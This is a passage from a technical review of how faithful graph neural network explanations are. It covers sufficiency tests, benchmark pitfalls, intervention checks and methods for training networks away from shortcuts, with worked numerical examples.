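A necessity test cannot expose a code of this kind, because the classifier does depend on the code. A sufficiency test can expose it, but only if it changes the graph in the right way. For example, if the test deletes the two red nodes and keeps the blue one, the extractor marks violet and the prediction flips.

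The test that Azzolin and colleagues propose, the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST), looks for any such change:

$$\text{EST}(R, G) = \max_{R \subseteq G' \subseteq G} d\big(f(G), f(G')\big)$$

$G'$ can be any graph that contains the explanation and lies within the original graph. There are too many to try them all, so the program samples 50. For each sample, it keeps the whole explanation, keeps each other node with probability one half, and then keeps each remaining edge with the same probability. It reports the largest change rather than the average, because many harmless deletions would dilute the effect of one that matters.

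Azzolin and colleagues ran EST and seven existing tests on the attacked networks and counted how many of the explanations, all known to be false, each test rejected. On RBGV, rejection rates were close to zero for the tests that delete random edges outside the explanation, swap the rest of the graph or alter the relevance scores. The test that deletes everything outside the explanation failed on SST2P, and the test that deletes the explanation failed on MUTAG. EST rejected about half of the explanations or more in all these cases. Azzolin and colleagues also trained networks to mark everything relevant to the task, to see whether the tests would accept explanations that really are sufficient. EST wrongly rejected 1% to 7% of these explanations. The swapping test rejected 35% to 93%, so its successes on other datasets are weak evidence that it can tell false explanations from sufficient ones.

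EST still misses many degenerate explanations, probably because it draws too few samples. If a graph has 60 red and 40 blue nodes, a random half of them has a blue majority about 2% of the time, so 50 samples have about a 60% chance of including one. With 70 red and 30 blue nodes, the chance per sample is about 1 in 50,000, and 50 samples will almost certainly miss it. Drawing more samples raised the rejection rate for GSAT on RBGV to about 65%.

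EST can also reject a faithful explanation, because deleting half a molecule may produce a graph so unusual that the prediction changes for that reason alone. Azzolin and colleagues accept these false alarms in order to catch more unfaithful explanations. A rejection doesn't show whether the explanation left out a shortcut or the causal subgraph.

### Degenerate explanations without an attacker

Azzolin and colleagues then trained the three designs normally, with settings chosen to keep explanations small. These are some of the results:

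| Dataset | Network | Accuracy | Rejected by EST | Rejected when deleting the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBGV | GSAT | 100.0% | 59% | 12% |
| RBGV | SMGNN | 98.9% | 87% | 54% |
| MNISTsp | GSAT | 94.7% | 2% | 1% |
| MNISTsp | SMGNN | 86.8% | 99.5% | 69% |
| SST2P | GSAT | 84.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SST2P | DIR | 82.5% | 50% | 38% |

On the digit images, SMGNN marked background pixels, whereas GSAT marked the digit itself. On SST2P, DIR marked punctuation and common function words. GSAT passed every test on SST2P because it marked the entire sentence, which is a sufficient explanation but useless because it doesn't single out any words.

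Degenerate explanations can therefore arise without an attacker. The experiment does not show how common they are in practice, because it favoured small explanations unusually strongly. On RBGV, for example, DIR could keep only 1% of each graph instead of 50%. It still predicted 98% of labels correctly, but EST rejected 70% of its explanations.

### Faithfulness as a goal

The disagreement between tests described earlier is one obstacle to avoiding unfaithful explanations by choosing or training networks for high faithfulness scores. The 2025 paper found several others.

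Some necessity scores don't fall when an explanation is padded with irrelevant edges. Suppose only one edge in an explanation matters. A test that deletes each marked edge with a probability of 30% removes that edge 30% of the time, whether the explanation has two edges or twenty. A test that deletes exactly one marked edge removes it half the time from the two-edge explanation and 5% of the time from the twenty-edge one. Azzolin and colleagues therefore recommend deleting a fixed number of edges, based on the average graph size in the dataset. They compared the top 30% of edges with the top 90% in GSAT's explanations for a synthetic motif dataset. The fixed-number score fell from 54 for the smaller explanation to 34 for the larger one, while the older score rose slightly, from 18 to 21.

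A perfectly faithful explanation can also be useless. Some GNNs are injective, which means they never map two different inputs to the same output. Any change to the graph then changes the output at least slightly, so the only strictly faithful explanation is the whole graph. For node classification with an L-layer network, it is everything within L steps of the node. This explanation is the same whatever the network has learned, so a useful explanation has to be smaller and give up some faithfulness.

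Self-explaining GNNs can avoid this, because their classifiers can ignore unmarked nodes completely. In practice, information from those nodes often leaks through, because some classifiers receive vectors that the extractor computed from the whole graph, and others receive unmarked nodes with scores slightly above zero. In *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023) had already questioned whether these networks' explanations are as faithful as promised. According to Azzolin and colleagues' summary of that study, the classifiers of popular designs seemed more faithful to random subgraphs than to their own explanations.

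Limiting the influence of the parts of a graph that a model scored as irrelevant helped only sometimes. When the classifier weighted nodes by relevance before combining them, faithfulness improved in 10 of 15 comparisons. Setting the scores of irrelevant parts to exactly zero raised the faithfulness of a design called RAGE from 33 to 46 on two datasets. On the synthetic motif dataset, the same change cut GSAT's accuracy from 92% to 53%, probably because exact zeros are hard to train with gradients.

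A network with a leak can mark the causal subgraph perfectly and still let the spurious part of the graph influence its prediction. Azzolin and colleagues prove that such a network cannot be reliable when the spurious part changes. In their tests of three networks on three synthetic datasets, performance changed less between ordinary and shifted data when the explanations were more faithful and closer to the causal subgraph (a correlation of −0.83).

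### Explanations with spare room

A loose limit on an explanation's size causes a different problem. Suppose a prediction depends on three of a graph's ten edges, and the size limit allows five. The extractor can fill the two spare places from the other seven edges in 21 ways, and all 21 explanations support the same prediction. Two training runs that fill the places at random would produce the same explanation about once in 21 times.

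*Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs* (Tai, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) identifies this redundancy as the main reason why networks trained with different random seeds give different explanations. The redundancy is hard to eliminate, but the paper found that combining several trained networks reduces the harm. In the example, averaging over many runs would give each needed edge a score of 1 and each unneeded edge a score of 2/7, or about 0.29. Averaging would not help if every run favoured the same unneeded edges.

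Explanations can include redundant parts, so different explanations from different seeds don't prove that the networks use different features. If Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov's networks had been self-explaining, their explanations might have contained the same reason and differed only in the redundant parts.

A self-explaining GNN may also mark different edges when it receives its own explanation as a new input. Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, connect this inconsistency to unfaithfulness and train networks to reduce it. Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, trace it to message passing. Lowering the scores of some edges changes the vectors of nearby nodes, which changes the scores of other edges, mostly unimportant ones.

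The proposed remedy, self-denoising, lowers the score of any edge whose relevance changes between the two passes. At a denoising strength of 1, if an edge's score falls from 0.8 to 0.3, the method multiplies 0.8 by 1 − 0.5 to get 0.4. An edge whose score falls from 0.7 to 0.65 ends up with about 0.67 and now ranks above the first. The method needs no retraining and adds about 4% to 6% more computation.

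A consistent explanation can still be unfaithful. In the idealised RBGV network, the green node on its own produces a tie, so the extractor marks it again. The explanation is perfectly consistent, but it contains none of the nodes that decided the original prediction.

Tightening the size limit also causes problems. With SMGNN on BA-2motifs, accuracy was about 95% to 97% under weak penalties but fell to 93% and then 81% as the penalty grew, and even the scores of important edges became unstable. A loose limit allows padding, while a very tight one can reduce accuracy or, as on RBGV, encourage the model to use its explanation as a code.

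### When the benchmark has the wrong answer

Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021), in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, objected to scoring explainers against a planted motif, since the network may use only part of the motif or none of it. As *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) describes their argument, a network that separates motif A from motif B can detect only B and predict A whenever B is absent. No part of a graph containing motif A is then the reason for the prediction, so an explainer cannot correctly identify the motif as the reason.

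*DT+GNN* (2022) gives real examples from a network built from decision trees, whose rules people can read. On graphs that contain either a house or a cycle, the network learned to recognise only houses and treated cycles as "not houses". On another benchmark, where the task is to tell cycle nodes from tree nodes, it only checked whether a node's neighbours had two links each. A correct explanation of that rule marks the neighbours' neighbours instead of the whole cycle.

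*Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) makes a similar point about BA-Shapes, a popular benchmark in which house-shaped motifs are attached to a random graph. Smaller motifs are enough to predict the labels, and the full house is not the most informative pattern. A faithful explainer that marks a smaller motif gets a lower score for leaving out the other edges of the house.

This undermines any claim that explanation quality did not rise with accuracy, if quality means agreement with a planted motif. Suppose a network first recognises houses by all six of their edges and is right 90% of the time. After further training, it recognises them by the triangle of the roof and is right 99% of the time. A faithful explainer marks six edges at first and three later, so its Jaccard overlap with the house falls from 1 to 0.5. Explanation quality seems to have halved, although the explainer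 was right both times. The network's reason got worse only if its future inputs include triangles that are not part of a house.

The same doubt applies to Li and colleagues' finding that explanations were no more accurate for correctly classified nodes than for misclassified ones, and to the networks that Proszewska and Siddharth compared on BA-2motifs. Low agreement with the motif may come from a shortcut, a sensible rule that uses less than the motif, a default answer or a poor explainer. Rathee and colleagues likewise consider it impossible to tell how much of a low score for agreement with human reasons comes from the network and how much from the explainer.

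High agreement can also mislead. In the popular synthetic benchmarks, motif nodes tend to have different numbers of neighbours from the other nodes. *Distill n' Explain* (2023) reports that a trivial method based on node degree, which ignores what the network does, would have ranked first among the explainers for GCNs.

The choice of score can also make a poor explanation look good, because a graph usually has few motif edges and many others. If six of 1,000 edges form the motif and an explainer ranks 60 wrong edges above all six, its AUC is still 0.94. Its average precision, which reflects how many of the top-ranked edges are correct, is only about 0.05. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* also warns about this difference.

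Most proposed remedies try to ensure that the network uses the known answer. Faber and colleagues designed three new benchmarks, called infection, community and saturation, to avoid these pitfalls. Agarwal and colleagues wrote ShapeGGen, which generates many datasets with known explanations and is meant to exclude surplus evidence and trivially correct answers. Azzolin and colleagues switched off the bias terms in the classifiers of their 2026 experiments, which makes default answers less likely. None of these remedies proves that a particular trained network uses the motif, so a developer still has to change the motif and see whether the prediction changes.

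Zhao et al. (2023), in *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment*, test explainers by using a shortcut as the known answer. In their MixMotif dataset, as in Spurious-Motif, a parameter controls how strongly the base graph correlates with the motif. They train one network on unbiased data and another on biased data, then tune each explainer on the unbiased network and apply it to the biased one. A good explainer should reveal that the biased network relies on the base, so an explanation that marks only the motif counts as a failure.

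## Tests by intervention, and training a network on the right reasons

An explanation that marks the chlorine atom gives a developer reason to suspect a shortcut but doesn't prove there is one, and an explanation that marks the nitro group doesn't rule one out. To find out what the network uses, the developer has to change the molecule, the test data or the network itself and see what happens to the predictions. If the network relies on a shortcut, the developer can try to train it to use something else.

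### Removing one pattern at a time

Take a toxic molecule that contains both a nitro group and a chlorine atom. Removing the chlorine leaves it toxic, while removing the nitro group makes it harmless. A third edit adds chlorine to a harmless molecule that has neither. Four networks that classify both original molecules correctly could respond to these edits in four different ways:

| The network predicts "toxic" if it finds | Chlorine removed (still toxic) | Nitro group removed (now harmless) | Chlorine added (still harmless) |
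|---|---|---|---|
| a nitro group | toxic | harmless | harmless |
| chlorine | harmless | toxic | toxic |
| either of them | toxic | toxic | toxic |
| both of them | harmless | harmless | harmless |

Removing the suspected shortcut is not enough to determine which patterns a network uses. The network that accepts either pattern still predicts "toxic" without the chlorine, because the nitro group is sufficient. The developer can detect its reliance on chlorine only by removing the nitro group and keeping the chlorine, or by adding chlorine to a harmless molecule. The network that needs both patterns changes its prediction when the developer removes the chlorine. This proves that it relies on chlorine, but not that it ignores the nitro group.

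Deleting an atom may leave an impossible molecule, so a developer might swap the chlorine for fluorine instead. But if the network treats fluorine like chlorine, the prediction will stay the same and the shortcut will go unnoticed. Trying several replacements on many molecules helps, as does making edits of the same size elsewhere for comparison.

### Edited graphs unlike any in training

A prediction can also change because the edited graph is unlike anything in the training data. Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023) demonstrated this in *GInX-Eval* with synthetic graphs that contain either a house or a grid motif. They first removed edges outside the motifs. This should not affect a network that uses the motifs, but accuracy fell. After they fine-tuned the network on graphs with the same kind of edges missing, removing those edges no longer reduced accuracy, but removing the motif edges still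 reduced it sharply.

Fine-tuning solves one problem, but it also changes the network under test. If a developer removed chlorine from all molecules and fine-tuned the chlorine network on them, it could learn to use the nitro group instead. Accuracy would hardly fall, so chlorine would seem unimportant even though the original network had used nothing else. Amara and colleagues note a similar effect with correlated edges, where accuracy may stay level until the last of them is removed. Their method therefore measures what a network can learn from the remaining edges, not exactly what the original network used.

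*Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) proposes smaller edits to the graph that leave the network unchanged. The method tests whether an explanation is necessary by removing only a random part of it, and whether it is sufficient by keeping all of it and a random part of the rest of the graph. The edited graphs stay closer to the originals, but each edit has a smaller effect, so the test needs many samples.

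Deleting an edge and blocking its message can also give different results. For example, if a node averages three messages and the test deletes two of the edges, the remaining message triples in weight, which may change the prediction even if the deleted messages did not matter. *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* proves that the two procedures agree exactly for GINs, which add up messages without such weights. For GCNs and attention networks, the paper ranked edges by Integrated Gradients in two ways, one for each kind of removal. In nine of 11 cases, each ranking scored better under its own kind of removal.

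### Shifted tests and shortcut-only baselines

Editing single graphs shows what a network does with those graphs, while a shifted test shows how much the shortcut matters across a dataset. If accuracy falls when the presence of chlorine is randomized, the network probably relied on chlorine, provided that nothing else changed. In Spurious-Motif, the test graphs are also larger, which lowers accuracy by itself. Training the same kind of network on data without the shortcut and giving it the same test provides a control. If this network does equally badly, the shortcut does not explain the low accuracy. Good accuracy on a shifted test rules out reliance only on the shortcut that the test changed.

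An easier check is to train a simple model on only the suspected shortcut. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) applies a GNN to graphs of language models' written reasoning and compares it with several such baselines. One uses only text length, and others use only the graph's size, density and degrees. A logistic regression on these graph statistics did worse than text length alone, so the statistics do not explain the GNN's advantage.

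As with word counts in software security, a baseline that matches the network shows only that the shortcut is enough to reach that accuracy on the dataset. If the network does better, it must use something more, although it may use the shortcut as well. The network's accuracy on the examples the baseline gets wrong is more informative. Suppose a chlorine-only model is right on 90 of 100 molecules and a GNN on 93. A GNN that nearly always follows chlorine would be right on the same 90 and on only three of the other ten. A GNN whose seven errors had nothing to do with chlorine would be right on about nine of those ten.

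### Suppressing hidden units

Raj and Mileo's reviewer suggested suppressing hidden units, which tests whether the network depends on them. The simplest way is to set a unit's activation to zero, but *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) warns that this often gives noisy results because it can cause disruptions that never occur in normal use. For example, a unit's activation might be 5 when a molecule has no chlorine and 6 when it does. Setting it to zero would give the later layers a value they never normally receive, whereas changing 6 to 5 would remove only the chlorine's effect.

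In activation patching, the developer runs the network on a molecule with chlorine and on a copy with another atom in its place, then transfers some activations from the first run to the second. If the prediction for the copy changes to "toxic", those activations carry the information about chlorine. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists several risks of the technique, including unnatural combinations of activations and several parts of the network doing the same job. The second risk occurs in GNNs, as in the MUTAG network of Xuanyuan and colleagues, which has redundant nitro detectors. They attribute this redundancy to training, which does nothing to make units behave differently. A developer who suppresses one unit and sees no effect should therefore suppress all similar units together.

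### A penalty on irrelevant nodes

Younesian and colleagues developed XIGL, a method that trains a network to stop using a shortcut. An expert marks which nodes of a graph are relevant to the label, and training then penalises the network's sensitivity to all other nodes. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{ce} + \lambda\, \frac{\sum_j (1 - e_j)\, s_j^2}{\sum_j s_j^2}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{ce}$ is the ordinary classification loss and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. For each node $j$, $e_j$ is 1 if the expert marked it as relevant and 0 otherwise. The input gradient $s_j$ measures how strongly the node affects the logarithms of the predicted probabilities, summed over the classes.

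In the earlier three-node molecule, the network's score had a gradient of 4 for chlorine and 0.5 for the nitro group. If the expert marks only the nitro group as relevant, the penalty is 16/(16 + 0.25), or about 0.98. If the two gradients were reversed, it would be about 0.02. Using log-probabilities multiplies both gradients by the same factor, which cancels out of the ratio.

The denominator stops the network from lowering the penalty simply by becoming less sensitive to every node, including the relevant ones. Without it, shrinking both gradients tenfold would cut the penalty a hundredfold, although chlorine would still matter eight times as much as the nitro group. With it, the penalty changes only when the network's relative sensitivity to the nodes changes.

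Younesian and colleagues tested XIGL on two datasets. ER-color contains the random graphs with purple or cyan nodes described earlier. The colour is an unusually strong signal, because its input value is 100 instead of the usual 1. CPatchMNIST contains the digit graphs with coloured corners that Azzolin and colleagues used, with random colours in the test. These are the accuracies on the shifted tests, with the spread over five training runs, when experts' markings were available for every training graph:

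| Network | ER-color, ordinary training | ER-color, XIGL | CPatchMNIST, ordinary training | CPatchMNIST, XIGL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 60.4 ± 11.4% | 71.2 ± 20.7% | 26.3 ± 12.6% | 30.6 ± 2.9% |
| GIN | 52.9 ± 4.2% | 74.2 ± 21.2% | 0.2 ± 0.1% | 33.4 ± 1.1% |
| GraphSAGE | 56.8 ± 14.2% | 70.5 ± 17.8% | 31.5 ± 6.9% | 30.7 ± 1.9% |
| GAT | 50.9 ± 4.2% | 74.3 ± 18.7% | 22.6 ± 3.9% | 25.3 ± 9.4% |

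On ER-color, where guessing gives 50%, all four networks improved by 11 to 23 points on average. The spreads of about 20 points suggest that the method worked in some runs and failed in others. For example, two runs at 100% and three at 57% would give almost exactly the result for GIN.

The gains on CPatchMNIST were smaller, and GraphSAGE had none. GIN's reported accuracy rose from 0.2% to 33.4%, but the starting figure is oddly low, because a network that followed random colours should still be right about 10% of the time. A score of 0.2% would make sense if the colours always matched a wrong digit, but Younesian and colleagues describe them as random. The figure may be a fraction, meaning 20%, which would make the gain about 13 points. Even with XIGL, all four networks misclassified about two thirds of the digits or more.

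The validation graphs did not contain the shortcut either. If Younesian and colleagues used them to choose the weight of the penalty, they had information that someone would lack if all their data contained the shortcut.

### Choosing which explanations to correct

Marking every training graph would take an expert a long time, so XIGL can also work in rounds. It starts with ten marked graphs, trains the network, selects a few more graphs for the expert and trains again. It added 100 graphs in total for ER-color and 500 for CPatchMNIST. Younesian and colleagues compared four ways of selecting them. Averaged over the four networks, the accuracies were:

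| Graphs that the expert marks | ER-color | CPatchMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Random ones | 59.9% | 28.0% |
| Those with the least certain predictions | 63.0% | 24.3% |
| Those with the most evenly spread gradients | 58.9% | 28.7% |
| Those with the most concentrated gradients | 59.3% | 28.3% |
| All training graphs | 72.6% | 30.0% |

Evenly spread gradients suggest that the network has not learned what to use, while concentrated ones may indicate an easy shortcut. Younesian and colleagues consider concentration the most consistently successful rule. But on average, neither rule beat random selection by more than a point on either dataset, which is negligible given how much the results varied.

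### Correcting an unfaithful explanation

The penalty changes the network only through the explanation, so it has little effect if the explanation misses the shortcut. For example, as described earlier, the gradient for chlorine is zero if the network's response is flat at the input values that occur in the data. The explanation then marks only the nitro group, the expert approves it, and the penalty is zero.

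Training could even produce such a response, because flattening the curve at those values lowers the penalty without removing the dependence on chlorine. Self-explaining networks can have a similar problem. Azzolin and colleagues trained some to mark the digit while still using the coloured corners. Younesian and colleagues acknowledge that correcting an unfaithful explanation may not help, and they plan to study this. Until then, a low penalty doesn't prove that the training worked, and the developer still has to remove the shortcut and check the predictions.

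Another obstacle is that a network may barely learn from the corrections. Teufel, Torresi and Friederich (2023), in *Quantifying the Intrinsic Usefulness of Attributional Explanations for Graph Neural Networks*, trained networks to reproduce known correct explanations and scored the networks' explanations by AUC. With gradient-based explanations from a GCN, the AUC for nodes rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and accuracy did not improve significantly. With MEGAN, a self-explaining attention network, the AUC rose from 0.64 to 0.94, and accuracy improved by 12 points. They suspect that supervising gradients has a weaker influence on the weights because it relies on second derivatives. XIGL also supervises gradients, which may partly explain its uneven results.

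### Scoring an explainer by performance under shift

Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026), in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, use a similar penalty, without the denominator, to evaluate explanation methods. They train a new network to ignore the nodes that an explainer considers irrelevant and measure how well it does on shifted data. Their Explanation-Generalization Score (EGS) is the relative improvement over an ordinary network:

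$$\text{EGS} = \frac{P_{\text{guided}} - P_{\text{ordinary}}}{P_{\text{ordinary}}} \times 100\%$$

$P$ is the balanced accuracy, which gives every class equal weight. If it rises from 60% to 63%, the score is 5%.

Zhang and colleagues used two synthetic datasets, in which the label depends on triangles or pentagons, and two sets of molecules. They divided each dataset into four groups by a property such as molecular weight, trained on one group and tested on the other three. With eight explainers, four kinds of GNN and repeated runs, they trained 11,200 networks.

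Networks guided by the known correct explanations usually improved most. For GATs, the scores in the main results ranged from 0.01% to 10.58%. Explainers mostly scored lower on the mutagenicity data, and one, Input×Gradient, had negative scores for two of the four groups. On the triangle data, many explainers scored exactly zero, mainly because the procedure was flawed. It reduced each explainer's output to its most common connected pattern, often three nodes in a row. That pattern occurs almost everywhere, so every node counted as relevant and there was nothing to penalise.

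The positive scores are also weaker evidence than they seem, because Zhang and colleagues report only the best result among the three test groups. If guidance had no effect and the three differences were independent noise, the best of them would still be positive seven times out of eight. A negative score is stronger evidence, because it means that guidance made the network worse on all three groups. This happened in two cases with GINs on one molecular dataset, even though the guidance came from the reference explanations.

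The EGS also does not measure faithfulness. An explainer that correctly marks chlorine for the chlorine network gets a low score, because a new network trained to focus on chlorine will do badly under shift. The score shows whether an explanation is a good guide to the causal subgraph, which is what Zhang and colleagues want to know, but not whether the explained network used that subgraph.

### Better explanations from a second pass

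Cai and colleagues tried to improve explanations without an expert. Their self-reflection method takes a trained self-explaining GNN and gives it its own explanation as a new input. At each pass, it multiplies the old edge scores by the new ones:

$$Z^{(t)} = F\big(G \odot Z^{(t-1)}\big) \cdot Z^{(t-1)}$$

$F$ is the part of the network that scores edges, and $G \odot Z$ is the graph with its edges weighted by the scores $Z$. An edge that scores 0.9 twice ends up with 0.81, while one that scores 0.6 and then 0.3 ends up with 0.18. The basic method needs no further training, but a second version also fine-tunes the network for ten epochs so that its scores change less between passes.

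Cai and colleagues applied both versions to GSAT on Spurious-Motif, where a higher $b$ means a stronger shortcut in training, and tested on random bases. With a GIN as the underlying network, the averages over four runs were:

| $b$ in training | Accuracy: GSAT | Accuracy: reflection | Accuracy: with fine-tuning | Explanation AUC: GSAT | Explanation AUC: reflection | Explanation AUC: with fine-tuning |
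|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 52.7% | 53.4% | 54.1% | 78.5 | 80.3 | 84.4 |
| 0.7 | 49.1% | 47.9% | 49.2% | 74.1 | 79.7 | 84.0 |
| 0.9 | 44.2% | 44.0% | 42.5% | 72.0 | 80.5 | 80.1 |

At $b = 0.9$, the explanations improved by more than eight points while accuracy stayed flat or fell slightly. Ranking the motif edges higher evidently does not help the classifier tell the motifs apart. Other underlying networks behaved differently. With LE, fine-tuning raised accuracy at $b = 0.7$ from 45.8% to 58.0%. With PNA, the most accurate of the three, fine-tuning at $b = 0.9$ lowered accuracy from 61.4% to 59.4% and explanation AUC from 88.7 to 81.1.

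The results on real molecules are hard to interpret. On MolHIV, the reported score rose from about 78% to 97%, but the first figure seems to be an AUC and the second an accuracy. A model could reach about 97% accuracy on this dataset by calling every molecule inactive, because so few are active. On MolBACE, scores fell from 73.8% to 68.3%, and to 61.8% with fine-tuning, but these scores may also mix AUC and accuracy.

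### Whether better reasons bring better accuracy

The answer depends on the test data. Suppose that chlorine predicts toxicity correctly for 90% of molecules, and that a network trained to ignore chlorine can recognise the nitro group well enough to be right 80% of the time:

| Network | Ordinary test | Shifted test with random chlorine |
|---|---|---|
| Uses chlorine | 90% | 50% |
| Uses the nitro group | 80% | 80% |

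Switching to the right reason lowers the network's accuracy by ten points on the ordinary test and raises it by thirty on the shifted one. A developer who looked only at ordinary accuracy would reject the better-founded network, and would be right to do so if chlorine remained just as informative wherever the network was used.

Graber and colleagues' affinity predictor GEMS shows the same pattern with real data. Removing near-copies from its training data increased its error on the usual benchmark but reduced its error on independent complexes. In the XIGL study, Younesian and colleagues published accuracies only for the shifted tests, so we cannot tell whether there was such a trade-off.

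Training a network on correct explanations can also raise its ordinary accuracy when training data are scarce. Teufel and colleagues trained pairs of MEGAN networks from identical starting weights. One network in each pair received only the labels, and the other also received the correct explanations. In their synthetic dataset, a red motif determined the label and a blue one was irrelevant. With 100 training graphs, the explanations raised accuracy by a median of 12 points. With 500, they made almost no difference, because both networks were already about 98% accurate.

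The quality of the explanations mattered too. Random explanations had no effect, apparently because the network could not learn to reproduce them. It could learn explanations that consistently marked the blue motif, and these significantly reduced accuracy once they replaced at least 80% of the correct ones. On real mutagenicity data with only ten training molecules, the correct explanations raised accuracy by 13 points, those from GNNExplainer by 9 and those from plain gradients by 7.
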